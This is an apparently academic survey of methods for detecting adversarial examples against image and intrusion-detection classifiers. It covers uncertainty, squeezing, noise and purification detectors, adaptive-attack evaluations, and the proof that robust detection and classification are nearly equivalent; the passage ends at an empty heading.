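U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷ_tᵀŷ_t − ȳᵀȳ.

This is the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes. Two passes that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have an uncertainty of 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08, and two identical passes have an uncertainty of 0.

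On CIFAR-10, 93% of Carlini–Wagner examples had higher uncertainty than the original image, and 88% had higher uncertainty than a randomly altered copy. For FGSM, the shares were 75% and 68%. Detecting adversarial examples is harder than comparing versions of one image, because a detector must apply one threshold to all images.

### Simplifying the image

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) change the image instead of the network. They argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that this detail gives attackers more ways to create adversarial examples. A squeezer removes some of the detail. One type reduces the number of brightness levels, for example from 256 to 8. Another smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

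The detector compares the class probabilities for the original input with those for each squeezed version. Xu and colleagues use the largest difference as the score. The next table shows the test applied to one attacked picture of a cat. The probabilities are invented, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences from the first row.

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Distance |
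|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | – |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1.06 |

The score is 1.06, so a detector with a threshold of, say, 0.8 rejects the picture. Reducing the number of brightness levels would not have been enough on its own to reject it, because the label stayed "dog" and the distance was only 0.50. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the probability of "cat" might fall from 0.90 to 0.88 in one altered version and 0.83 in the other, and the detector would accept it.

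The two squeezers suit different attacks. A median filter removes a single strongly changed pixel, which rounding would leave in place. Rounding works better against faint changes to many pixels, especially in images that are almost black and white. On handwritten digits, rounding each pixel to black or white restores any pixel that was originally fully black or white and was changed by less than half the brightness range.

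Rounding probably helps less on photographs. With 8 levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 brightness steps apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, rounding removes an increase of 8 steps from about 78% of them but moves the other 22% up a whole level. The average increase is still 8 steps, so the attack would lower a linear classifier's margin by about as much as it would without rounding.

Xu and colleagues tested combinations of squeezers on eleven attacks, assuming the attacker did not know about the detector. The combinations detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false positive rate of around 5%. For the Carlini–Wagner attacks alone, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine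 Learning* (2019) also concludes that a detector needs several squeezers to cover different types of attack.

### Adding noise and comparing class scores

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test based on the gaps between class scores, or log-odds. Let y be the predicted label and f_y(x) its score before the softmax. The log-odds of another class z are f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is negative because y has the highest score. The test has four steps:

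1. Add random noise to many copies of the input.
2. Compute how much the log-odds of each class z rise on average.
3. Standardise these changes, so that an unusually large rise stands out.
4. Flag the input if any class rises by more than a threshold. That class is also the best guess at the true label.

Suppose an attacked image of a cat scores 6.0 for "dog" and 5.5 for "cat", and the average scores over its noisy copies are 5.0 for "dog" and 6.0 for "cat". The log-odds of "cat" against "dog" rise from −0.5 to +1.0. For a clean image, they should hardly change.

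The test depends on the decision boundary being curved. In a linear classifier, the effects of the noise cancel on average, so the expected log-odds stay the same even for an adversarial example. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) made 25 noisy copies of each adversarial example and took a majority vote on the label. Near a flat boundary, the vote should recover the original label at most about half the time. With noise of L2 length 1.0, it recovered 99% of BIM examples on ImageNet and 80% on CIFAR-10. These results suggest that the boundary often curves as the test requires, leaving many adversarial examples in narrow regions surrounded on most sides by the original class.

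The noise has to be the right size, however. With noise of length 10, the vote recovered only about 15% of the BIM examples on CIFAR-10. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also report that attacks designed with knowledge of the log-odds test exposed weaknesses in it.

### Moving the image back towards the data

Some methods use a generative model to move the input towards the data manifold, unlike noise and smoothing, which take no account of what real images look like. A detector can then measure how far the image moved or check whether the predicted label changed. Many of these methods classify the new image instead of using it for detection, an approach researchers call purification.

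MagNet (2017) passes the image through an autoencoder trained on clean images. Defense-GAN (2018) searches a generative model's latent codes for the one whose decoded image is closest to the input. PixelDefend (2018) uses a model that assigns each image a probability, and looks for a more probable image close to the input.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, give conditions under which a successful attack must leave a large reconstruction error:

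- People give an image the same label after any change of size up to τ.
- The autoencoder reconstructs every clean image to within κ, which is at most τ.
- The classifier gives an image the label that people would give its reconstruction.

If an adversarial example is within (τ − κ)/2 of the original image, and its reconstruction is within (τ + κ)/2 of the adversarial example, then the reconstruction is within τ of the original. People would then give the reconstruction the original label, and so would the classifier, so the attack would have failed. Every successful attack of this size therefore has a reconstruction error above (τ + κ)/2. With τ = 0.10 and κ = 0.02, successful attacks of up to 0.04 would have errors above 0.06, at least three times that of any clean image.

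Autoencoders for photographs are probably not accurate enough for this guarantee. Shamir and colleagues trained autoencoders on CIFAR-10 that had an average L2 error of 7.9. With κ at that value, covering attacks of length 0.5 would require τ to be at least 8.9, and people would be very unlikely to give the same label after every change that large. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when they are not met.

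Yang and colleagues train a VAE and a classifier together with a shared encoder, so that the reconstruction tends to match the predicted label. If an attack makes the classifier mistake another digit for a 2, the reconstruction may also look like a 2. To purify an image, they search within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 for the change that most improves the VAE's training objective, which rewards an accurate reconstruction and a typical latent code. They repeat the search from 16 random starting points and classify the best result.

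On CIFAR-10, purification raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against AutoAttack from 0.04% to 63.16%, but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images from 94.82% to 85.12%. Those attacks did not take the purification step into account. Accuracy fell to 57.15% under an adaptive attack that ran the purification but computed the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. In a smaller network, replacing the VAE with a plain autoencoder reduced accuracy under the same kind of attack from 47.43% to 0.70%.

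Purification takes about 100 times as long as ordinary classification. It also scales poorly to more classes, reducing accuracy on ordinary images from 72.37% to 42.96% on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues suggest purifying only images that a detector has flagged, which would avoid most of this loss.

### Purification with diffusion models

Nie and colleagues (2022) purify images by adding enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then removing the noise with a diffusion model. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, and too much erases the object.

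They reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In 2023, Lee and Kim re-evaluated the method with gradients approximated specifically for diffusion models and measured 51.13%. Lee and Kim's own version of diffusion purification did somewhat better. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Yang and colleagues collected, next to their own.

| Purification method | Accuracy, standard attacks | Accuracy, adaptive attacks |
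|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (2018) | 46.00% | 9.00% |
| Diffusion, Nie and colleagues (2022) | 71.29% | 51.13% |
| Diffusion, Lee and Kim (2023) | 70.31% | 56.88% |
| VAE, Yang and colleagues (2024) | 63.09% | 57.15% |

The figures for adaptive attacks are upper bounds, so a stronger attack could erase the VAE's narrow lead. The attack on the VAE ran for only 50 steps with a crude approximation of the gradient, and a better approximation lowered the accuracy of Nie and colleagues' method by 20 percentage points. All four figures are also well below the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench achieves with a single pass per image.

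### Combining the manifold with the decision boundary

In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues combine a manifold check with a noise test to protect network intrusion detectors. An attacker can disguise malicious traffic, for instance by making a connection last longer, but the traffic must still carry out the attack. The researchers therefore expect the disguised traffic to stay close to the manifold of malicious traffic even when the classifier labels it "benign".

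The first score measures this inconsistency. A separate model spreads labels from known samples to nearby ones, so that points in the same cluster tend to get the same label. If p is this model's vector of class probabilities and q is the classifier's, the score is

‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖.

The first score is 0 when the two vectors are equal and 2 − √2, or about 0.59, when each puts all its probability on a different class. The second score covers cases where the two manifolds lie so close together that the first may fail. To compute it, the detector adds noise to the input many times and subtracts the length of the average prediction from the average length of the predictions. A logistic regression trained on adversarial examples combines the two scores.

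On NSL-KDD, a set of network connection records, the manifold score alone performed about as well as its combination with the noise score. At a false positive rate of 5%, the manifold score flagged between 94% and 98% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, compared with 17% to 71% for the noise score and 93% to 98% for the combination. The abstract reports 98.41% for the combined system, but the detailed results give that figure for the manifold score alone. The combination was more useful on a second dataset with several types of intrusion, where it caught 95% of FGSM examples at a false positive rate of 6.7%, compared with 9.1% for the manifold score.

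### Attacking the input again

If an adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, a second attack should easily push it back. Attack as Defense, a 2021 detector, uses this idea by attacking every input and flagging those whose label changes after unusually few steps.

Morimoto and colleagues use a second attack to recover the original label. They take an input that a detector has flagged and move it along the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in the current label, until the label changes. They use the new label as their estimate of the original one.

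Attacking the adversarial examples a second time recovered more than 90% of the original labels for all seven attacks tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, when the first attack aimed for any wrong label. The second attack needed to change the input very little. On CIFAR-10, BIM perturbations had an average length of 0.27, and a second BIM attack reversed them with a change of 0.0008.

Recovery is harder when the attacker targets a label to which the classifier had assigned a low probability. When FGSM targeted the fifth most probable class, the method recovered 12% to 17% of the labels. FGSM's single large step moved the image far from its original class, often with other classes in between. BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks on the same target made much smaller changes, and the method still recovered more than 80% of the labels.

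The method also needs the detector to pass on only adversarial examples. If the detector flags a correctly classified image, the second attack replaces the correct label with a wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with Attack as Defense, which wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack it used. They did not test their method against an attacker who knew about it.

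### Two cases where the premise fails

A natural image can lie close to a class boundary, and an adversarial example can lie far from one. The linear CIFAR-10 classifier used earlier shows both cases. With perturbations limited to 8/255, random noise typically moves its margin by 0.017, while an attack can lower it by 0.96. In the table, a negative margin means the label is wrong.

| Input | Margin | Noisy copies with a different label |
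|---|---|---|
| Typical natural image | 0.10 | about 4 in a billion |
| Natural image near the boundary | 0.01 | 28% |
| Adversarial example just past the boundary | −0.001 | 48% |
| Adversarial example using the full permitted change | −0.86 | practically none |

A noise test easily separates the first row from the third. But it may also flag the natural image near the boundary, and it accepts the last adversarial example as readily as the typical natural image.

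Wang and colleagues expect few correctly classified inputs to lie near the decision boundary in a high-dimensional space, but their results suggest that there are enough to weaken detection at low false positive rates. Against BIM on NSL-KDD, the noise score caught 28% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5% and 99% at a rate of 15%, so up to a tenth of the clean inputs had scores in the same range as most of the adversarial ones.

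An attacker can produce the high-confidence case deliberately. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class's score should exceed every other, and BIM can keep running after the label has changed. Feinman and colleagues tested BIM on CIFAR-10 both ways, stopping at the boundary and running well past it. When the attack stopped at the boundary, 83% of the adversarial examples had a higher dropout uncertainty than their originals. When it ran well past the boundary, only 4% did, so a detector that relied on uncertainty would usually have rated the attacked image as safer than the original. Latent density still revealed these examples, as 99% had a lower density than their originals.

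The classifier's confidence in its error also affected MANDA's two scores differently. When Wang and colleagues raised the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and true classes from 10% to 80%, the AUC of the noise score fell from 0.93 to 0.90, while that of the manifold score stayed at about 0.97. A more confident error makes the classifier's output differ more from the manifold model's, unless the attack also fools the manifold model.

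*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger versions of existing attacks could get past combined squeezers with minimal visual distortion, even though higher confidence usually requires a larger perturbation, which might make the attack easier to see.

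## Evaluating detectors against attackers who know about them

High-confidence adversarial examples get past some detectors even though the attacker raised the classifier's confidence for other reasons. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a single permitted perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector.

### Three levels of knowledge

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker:

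- A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but does not know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the developer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Other papers use these names differently. For example, Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector, so readers should check each paper's definitions before comparing results.

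More knowledge can only help an attacker, who is free to ignore it, so a detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker fails at all three levels. A detector is safe at every level if it withstands every possible perfect-knowledge attack. Success against a zero-knowledge attacker shows only that the detector can catch existing attacks when the attacker doesn't try to evade detection.

This is why evaluators ask for adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence has been completely specified and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence to stop that attack, the evaluator has to design a new one for the changed version. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a final test on data that the developer has not used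 for tuning.

### Ten detectors on two datasets

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used their own L2 attack and always aimed for a particular wrong label. When an informed attacker succeeded, they also recorded the mean L2 length of the perturbation, since a detector that forces attackers to make larger changes still has some value. The table gives the main results, with a dash where they report no separate test.

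| Method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge (mean L2 change) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: 98.5% flagged | MNIST: from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate binary network | MNIST: 98% accuracy | MNIST: from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Subnetwork on hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 81% flagged, 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
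| Classifier limited to leading components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Cascade on hidden layers (first stage) | MNIST: 62% flagged, 37% false positives; CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | – |
| Two-sample test | No difference found | – |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST: 75% flagged; CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: from 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10: about fivefold, to 1.1 |
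| Blurring | 80% no longer fooled the classifier | No increase |

Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had claimed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. For example, the subnetwork that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's hidden layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and only at a threshold that also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner had trouble training this detector, so the original might have done somewhat better. But their version matched the original's 99% on simple attacks, which suggests that most of the drop came from the change of attack.

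The cascade did even worse, rejecting 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images when the false alarms of all its stages were added up. The two-sample test had needed only 50 examples to detect most of the attacks its designers tried, but it detected no difference with 100 attacked MNIST images or 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Kernel density is meant to be low for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, however, the attacked image had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, so the detector rated it as more natural. Feinman and colleagues had found that 90% of Carlini–Wagner examples had a lower density than a noisy copy of the same image. These results are hard to reconcile unless the score depends heavily on the network or the attack settings. Lee and colleagues found that a density detector performed near chance against the same type of attack, which also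 suggests that Feinman and colleagues' result does not hold for other networks.

An attacker with full knowledge defeated every method. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two (kernel density and the classifier limited to leading components) seem to have helped only on simple data or simple networks. The largest average perturbation needed against the hidden-layer subnetwork had an L2 length of 0.227, which changes each colour value by only about one brightness step out of 255 when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

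Dropout uncertainty was the hardest of the ten detectors to evade. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack that took the detector into account. They attributed this to the attack's objective, which was difficult to optimise, and a second attack with a better objective succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. They consider dropout the only method they did not completely break, because it made the required change to CIFAR-10 images about five times larger. That change was still only about five brightness steps per colour value, too small for people to see.

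### A signal from blank borders

One of the ten methods uses principal component analysis to detect adversarial examples. Its designers had noticed that adversarial images have more weight on the last components, the directions in which natural images vary least. The off-manifold argument predicts this pattern, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed it on MNIST.

They then traced the cause to pixels near the image border. Each MNIST image is a smaller picture of a digit centred on a 28-by-28 grid, so most of these pixels are zero in practically every image. The last 74 of the 784 components consist largely of border pixels and account for less than 10^(−30) of the variance. An attack that makes a few border pixels slightly grey is easy to see in these components, but an attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged.

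The same analysis found no difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the whole frame. The signal came from how MNIST was assembled. Many of the defences that increased the perturbation needed for an attack on MNIST increased it much less on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner advise against judging any defence on MNIST alone.

A weak baseline can also make a defence look more effective than it is. A small network given only the 25 leading components of each digit was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network given all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to fool than either. When Carlini and Wagner combined the reduction to leading components with a convolutional network, the benefit disappeared.

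### Obfuscated gradients

Most strong attacks follow a gradient, so a defence can seem robust merely because its gradient is useless. Suppose a system rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. Images that fool the system still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search method.

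Athalye and his co-authors call this effect obfuscated gradients when it follows from the design of the defence. They describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because of rounding or numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence uses random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, as some purification methods do.

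"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not contradict their designers' claims.

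Ma and colleagues had tried an informed attack on their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector, one of the seven, and reported that it never succeeded. The attack failed because the LID score depends on the input's nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image, so a gradient computed for the current neighbours can point in a poor direction.

Athalye and colleagues evaded the LID detector by attacking only the classifier. They made high-confidence adversarial examples with L-infinity changes of at most 0.015, about half the usual limit. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. A high LID may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a general property of adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues, who proposed LID, told them it was meant for studying adversarial examples,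 not as a defence.

Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one a generative model can produce, was the one defence that the attacks broke only partly. It rests on the assumption that images on the generator's manifold are safe. But on MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples on that manifold, with perturbations on average 1.46 times as long as those needed against an undefended classifier. Even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would then misclassify it.

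The real system searches imperfectly for the closest image, so it moved these adversarial examples to other points and many of the attacks failed. A different attack on the complete system reduced its accuracy to 55%. The remaining protection therefore came from flaws in the projection, and a better generative model or a more thorough search might remove them. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres had already shown that a classifier can make errors on a known manifold, and the same problem defeats this defence, which is built on the manifold idea.

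### Signs of a weak evaluation

An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the search is poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists four results that point to a poor search:

1. **A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.** This happened in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests of *GraphRectify*, where FGSM did more damage than a 100-step attack.
2. **An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.** Thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, showed this sign when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under its designers' full-access attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network.
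3. **An attack with no size limit sometimes fails.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a genuine picture of another class, which the detector would normally accept. The reported failure of every informed attack on LID was therefore a warning, and so was the designers' attack on Defense-GAN, which fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
4. **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** Testers can check this by drawing 100,000 or more points from the permitted ball.

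A defence that shows none of these signs may still have been tested badly, because the attack may be maximising the wrong quantity. Suppose the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's score, and the detector rejects any input that scores above 1. The table shows two possible perturbations, with invented numbers.

| Perturbation | Classifier's loss | Detector's score | Objective | Result |
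|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | Wrong label, but rejected |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Wrong label and accepted |

The attack selects A because A has the higher objective value, although only B defeats the whole system. Even a perfect search would return A, and the evaluation would record a failed attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such an objective inconsistent and found that several published evaluations had used one.

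### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, defenders had largely accepted that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They wanted to know whether the newer defences were actually robust.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, including the log-odds test from *The Odds are Odd*. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, and the paper reports the results for every one. New attacks circumvented all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model without the defence. When sent the results, all but one of the defences' designers replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. Because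 the defences were not a random sample, the results don't show what share of all defences would fail, but they do show that a peer-reviewed adaptive evaluation is weak evidence of robustness.

The successful attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders often reused an attack that had broken an earlier method without adapting it to their own defence. Some used attacks that ignored part of the defence, or added terms to the objective that made it harder to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many detectors accept an adversarial image whose hidden-layer activations match those of a genuine image from another class. This is a basic difficulty for any score computed from latent representations, because little in those representations distinguishes such an image from a genuine one.

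No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This limits what a standard test can show about a detector. AutoAttack, for instance, attacks only the classifier, so a detector that catches every AutoAttack example has passed only a zero-knowledge test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

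Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. Some version of these ideas may well improve robustness, but its designers would need a strong adaptive evaluation to show that it does.

### What defenders reply

A detector that does not stop attacks can still be useful if it forces attackers to use larger perturbations. On MNIST, the kernel density and dropout detectors nearly doubled the required perturbation, to a size that people begin to notice, which could matter where a person also looks at the images. No method achieved this on CIFAR-10.

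The argument is much weaker when the obstacle to an attack is computing time. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence is no more robust than another merely because attacks on it take ten seconds instead of one. Estimates of the computing time needed can also be wrong. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its designers dismissed an attack over many of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by sampling the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

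Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker without access to the detector's parameters, which addresses the objection that real attackers rarely know them. They gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a substitute for the extra-class network, attacked the substitute, and then tried the resulting adversarial examples on the real network. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean L2 change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 against an undefended network under the same conditions, so the detector increased the required change by only 4%. Hiding the parameters had a larger effect, since an attacker with full access to the extra-class network needed a change of only 2.26.

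Keeping other detectors secret did little to protect them either. An attacker with 5% of the training data did as well against the kernel density detector as one with full knowledge. Attacks built on a substitute model beat the dropout detector on MNIST 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes to the images were 15% larger. These attackers still knew the type of detector and had suitable data, so the results do not cover someone who can only submit images and read the answers. Athalye and colleagues also concede that one defence, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it chooses the patches.

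Defenders also present detection as one layer among several. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the transferred detector in *GraphRectify* as an additional mechanism at test time, and their verifier in *Learning to Verify* as a complement to an existing classifier. A second layer helps if attacks that pass one layer tend to fail at the other. But the attacker can optimise against all the layers at once, and Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

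Adding a defence layer can even reduce robustness. On CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under the improved attack, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined model had been trained against a weaker attack, which left it vulnerable to the stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in many of the combined defences they tested. Showing that layers improve robustness together therefore requires testing the complete system and comparing it with its best single layer.

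### A checklist applied to two recent detectors

The checks below combine the recommendations of these three evaluation papers. The table applies them to Yun and colleagues' 2025 layer-inconsistency detector and to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 verifier, a second network trained on attacks against itself.

| Check | Layer inconsistency | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| States the attacker's limits and knowledge | Yes | Yes |
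| Attacks the detector's own score and the classifier together | Yes, with one attack on CIFAR-10 | Yes, with several attacks on three datasets |
| Shows that the attack works | In part: it reduced four rival detectors to 0% at 8/255 | In part: at least 96.4% of attacks produced the intended wrong label, and 97% to 100% of successful ones got past four rival detectors |
| Tries an attack with no size limit | No | No |
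| Uses more than one norm in the informed attack | No | Yes |
| Gives the detection rate at 1% false positives | No, uses 5% and 50% | Yes |
| Releases code | Yes | Yes |

Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.994 against PGD on CIFAR-10 when the attacker is unaware of the detector. Against an informed attacker, at a false positive rate of 5%, they report a "robust accuracy" of 75.4% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, and 33.7% at the usual limit of 8/255. They must be counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence, because robust accuracy reaches 99.6% at a false positive rate of 50%, which is more than the classifier could plausibly label correctly. This means that at 8/255 the attacker got a wrong label past the detector on about two thirds of the images. The adversarially trained models in Bunzel's survey, which had no detector, labelled 53.4% of attacked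 images correctly on average at the same limit.

Even 33.7% may be too high. The detector converts its two scores into ranks among the scores of clean images, and a rank changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack has to replace the ranking with a smooth approximation, and the paper's main text does not explain how its attack handled this. Yun and colleagues also leave for future work the most obvious adaptive attack on this detector, one designed to violate their central assumption that the damage is concentrated in a few layers.

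The evaluation of the verifier is more thorough, which is partly why its results look worse. Under the L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the verifier caught about 22% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 39% at 5%. Under the L2 attack, it caught only 2.7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, so at that threshold it was more likely to reject an ordinary image than an attacked one. This failure isn't visible in the AUC of 0.65, which suggests a weak but usable detector. *GraphRectify* gives only an AUC and an accuracy at one fixed threshold (70.8%), and a user can't determine from either number how many attacks it would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

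Two choices in the evaluation still favour the verifier. All the attacks on it were targeted, although Tramèr and colleagues note that defence designers normally let the attacker aim for any wrong label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also report each attack separately. A real attacker could try them all on an image and keep whichever worked, so Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. By that count, the share of attacks that get past the verifier could only stay the same or rise.

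## Whether detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner concluded from their attacks that detection is much harder than researchers had recognised. Detection seems easier than robust classification because, if an attack makes a network classify a picture of a cat as a dog, a detector only has to flag the picture, while a robust classifier has to label it a cat. But Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are equivalent if computing time is unlimited and the detector's distance limit is twice the classifier's.

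### Robustness for a classifier that may reject

Let f be a system that gives each input either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. It is robust with rejection at distance ε on an image x with label y if

1. it accepts the unperturbed image and labels it correctly: f(x) = y;
2. for every x̂ within ε of x, f(x̂) is either y or ⊥.

Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of test images that meet two conditions: the system accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and no allowed perturbation of it gets a wrong label accepted. Suppose a system mislabels 6 of 100 clean images and wrongly rejects another 4, and an attacker gets a wrong label accepted for 30 of the remaining 90. Its robust accuracy with rejection is at most 60%. A system that rejects everything scores zero because no image meets the first condition.

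Under this definition, rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, but rejecting the same image after one pixel has changed by a single brightness step does not, even though an ordinary camera could cause such a change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore makes the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the perturbation. *ATRO* (2020), a method for training two-class classifiers, gives every rejection a fixed penalty c and every wrong label a penalty of 1. The value of c has to lie between 0 and 1/2, because with no penalty the system could reject everything, and with a penalty above 1/2 rejecting would be worse on average than guessing at random between the two classes.

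### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr starts from a detector that is robust with rejection at distance ε and builds a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly attacked image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for x′, or a random label if there is no such image.

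This classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every image x on which the detector is robust at ε. To see why, suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. By the triangle inequality, any x′ that the search finds satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Within ε of x, the detector either rejects an input or gives it the true label. It accepted x′, so its label for x′ is the true one. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

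For example, suppose each input is a single number and ε = 4. The detector labels inputs up to 11 "A", rejects those between 11 and 15, and labels those from 15 upwards "B". It is robust on the clean input 10, which belongs to class A, because every number from 6 to 14 is labelled "A" or rejected.

| Attacked input | Detector | Range searched | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (moved by 2) | Rejects | 10 to 14 | A, correct |
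| 14 (moved by 4) | Rejects | 12 to 16 | B, wrong |

In the first row, the search can find accepted numbers only between 10 and 11, all labelled "A". In the second row, the attacker uses the full distance of 4, and every accepted number in range belongs to the other class. The detector handles both attacks, but the classifier built from it handles only the smaller one.

Tramèr compares detecting and classifying adversarial examples to detecting and correcting errors in a code. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect any error that flips at most two digits. A receiver who gets 011 therefore knows that something went wrong, but has to assume that at most one digit flipped to conclude that the message was 111.

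### Turning a classifier into a detector

The construction also works in reverse, turning a robust classifier into a detector. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. Suppose this detector accepted an input x̂ that is within ε of a clean image x but has the wrong label. The midpoint of x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give the midpoint the same wrong label as x̂, because the detector accepted x̂, but it must also give the midpoint the true label of x, because it is robust on x. This is a contradiction, so the detector rejects every such x̂.

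The detector rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust at ε/2, so its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Results for certified defences come close to this prediction. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 39% at an L-infinity distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector with a proven 37% at 8/255. The corresponding figures are 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255.

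### What the equivalence leaves open

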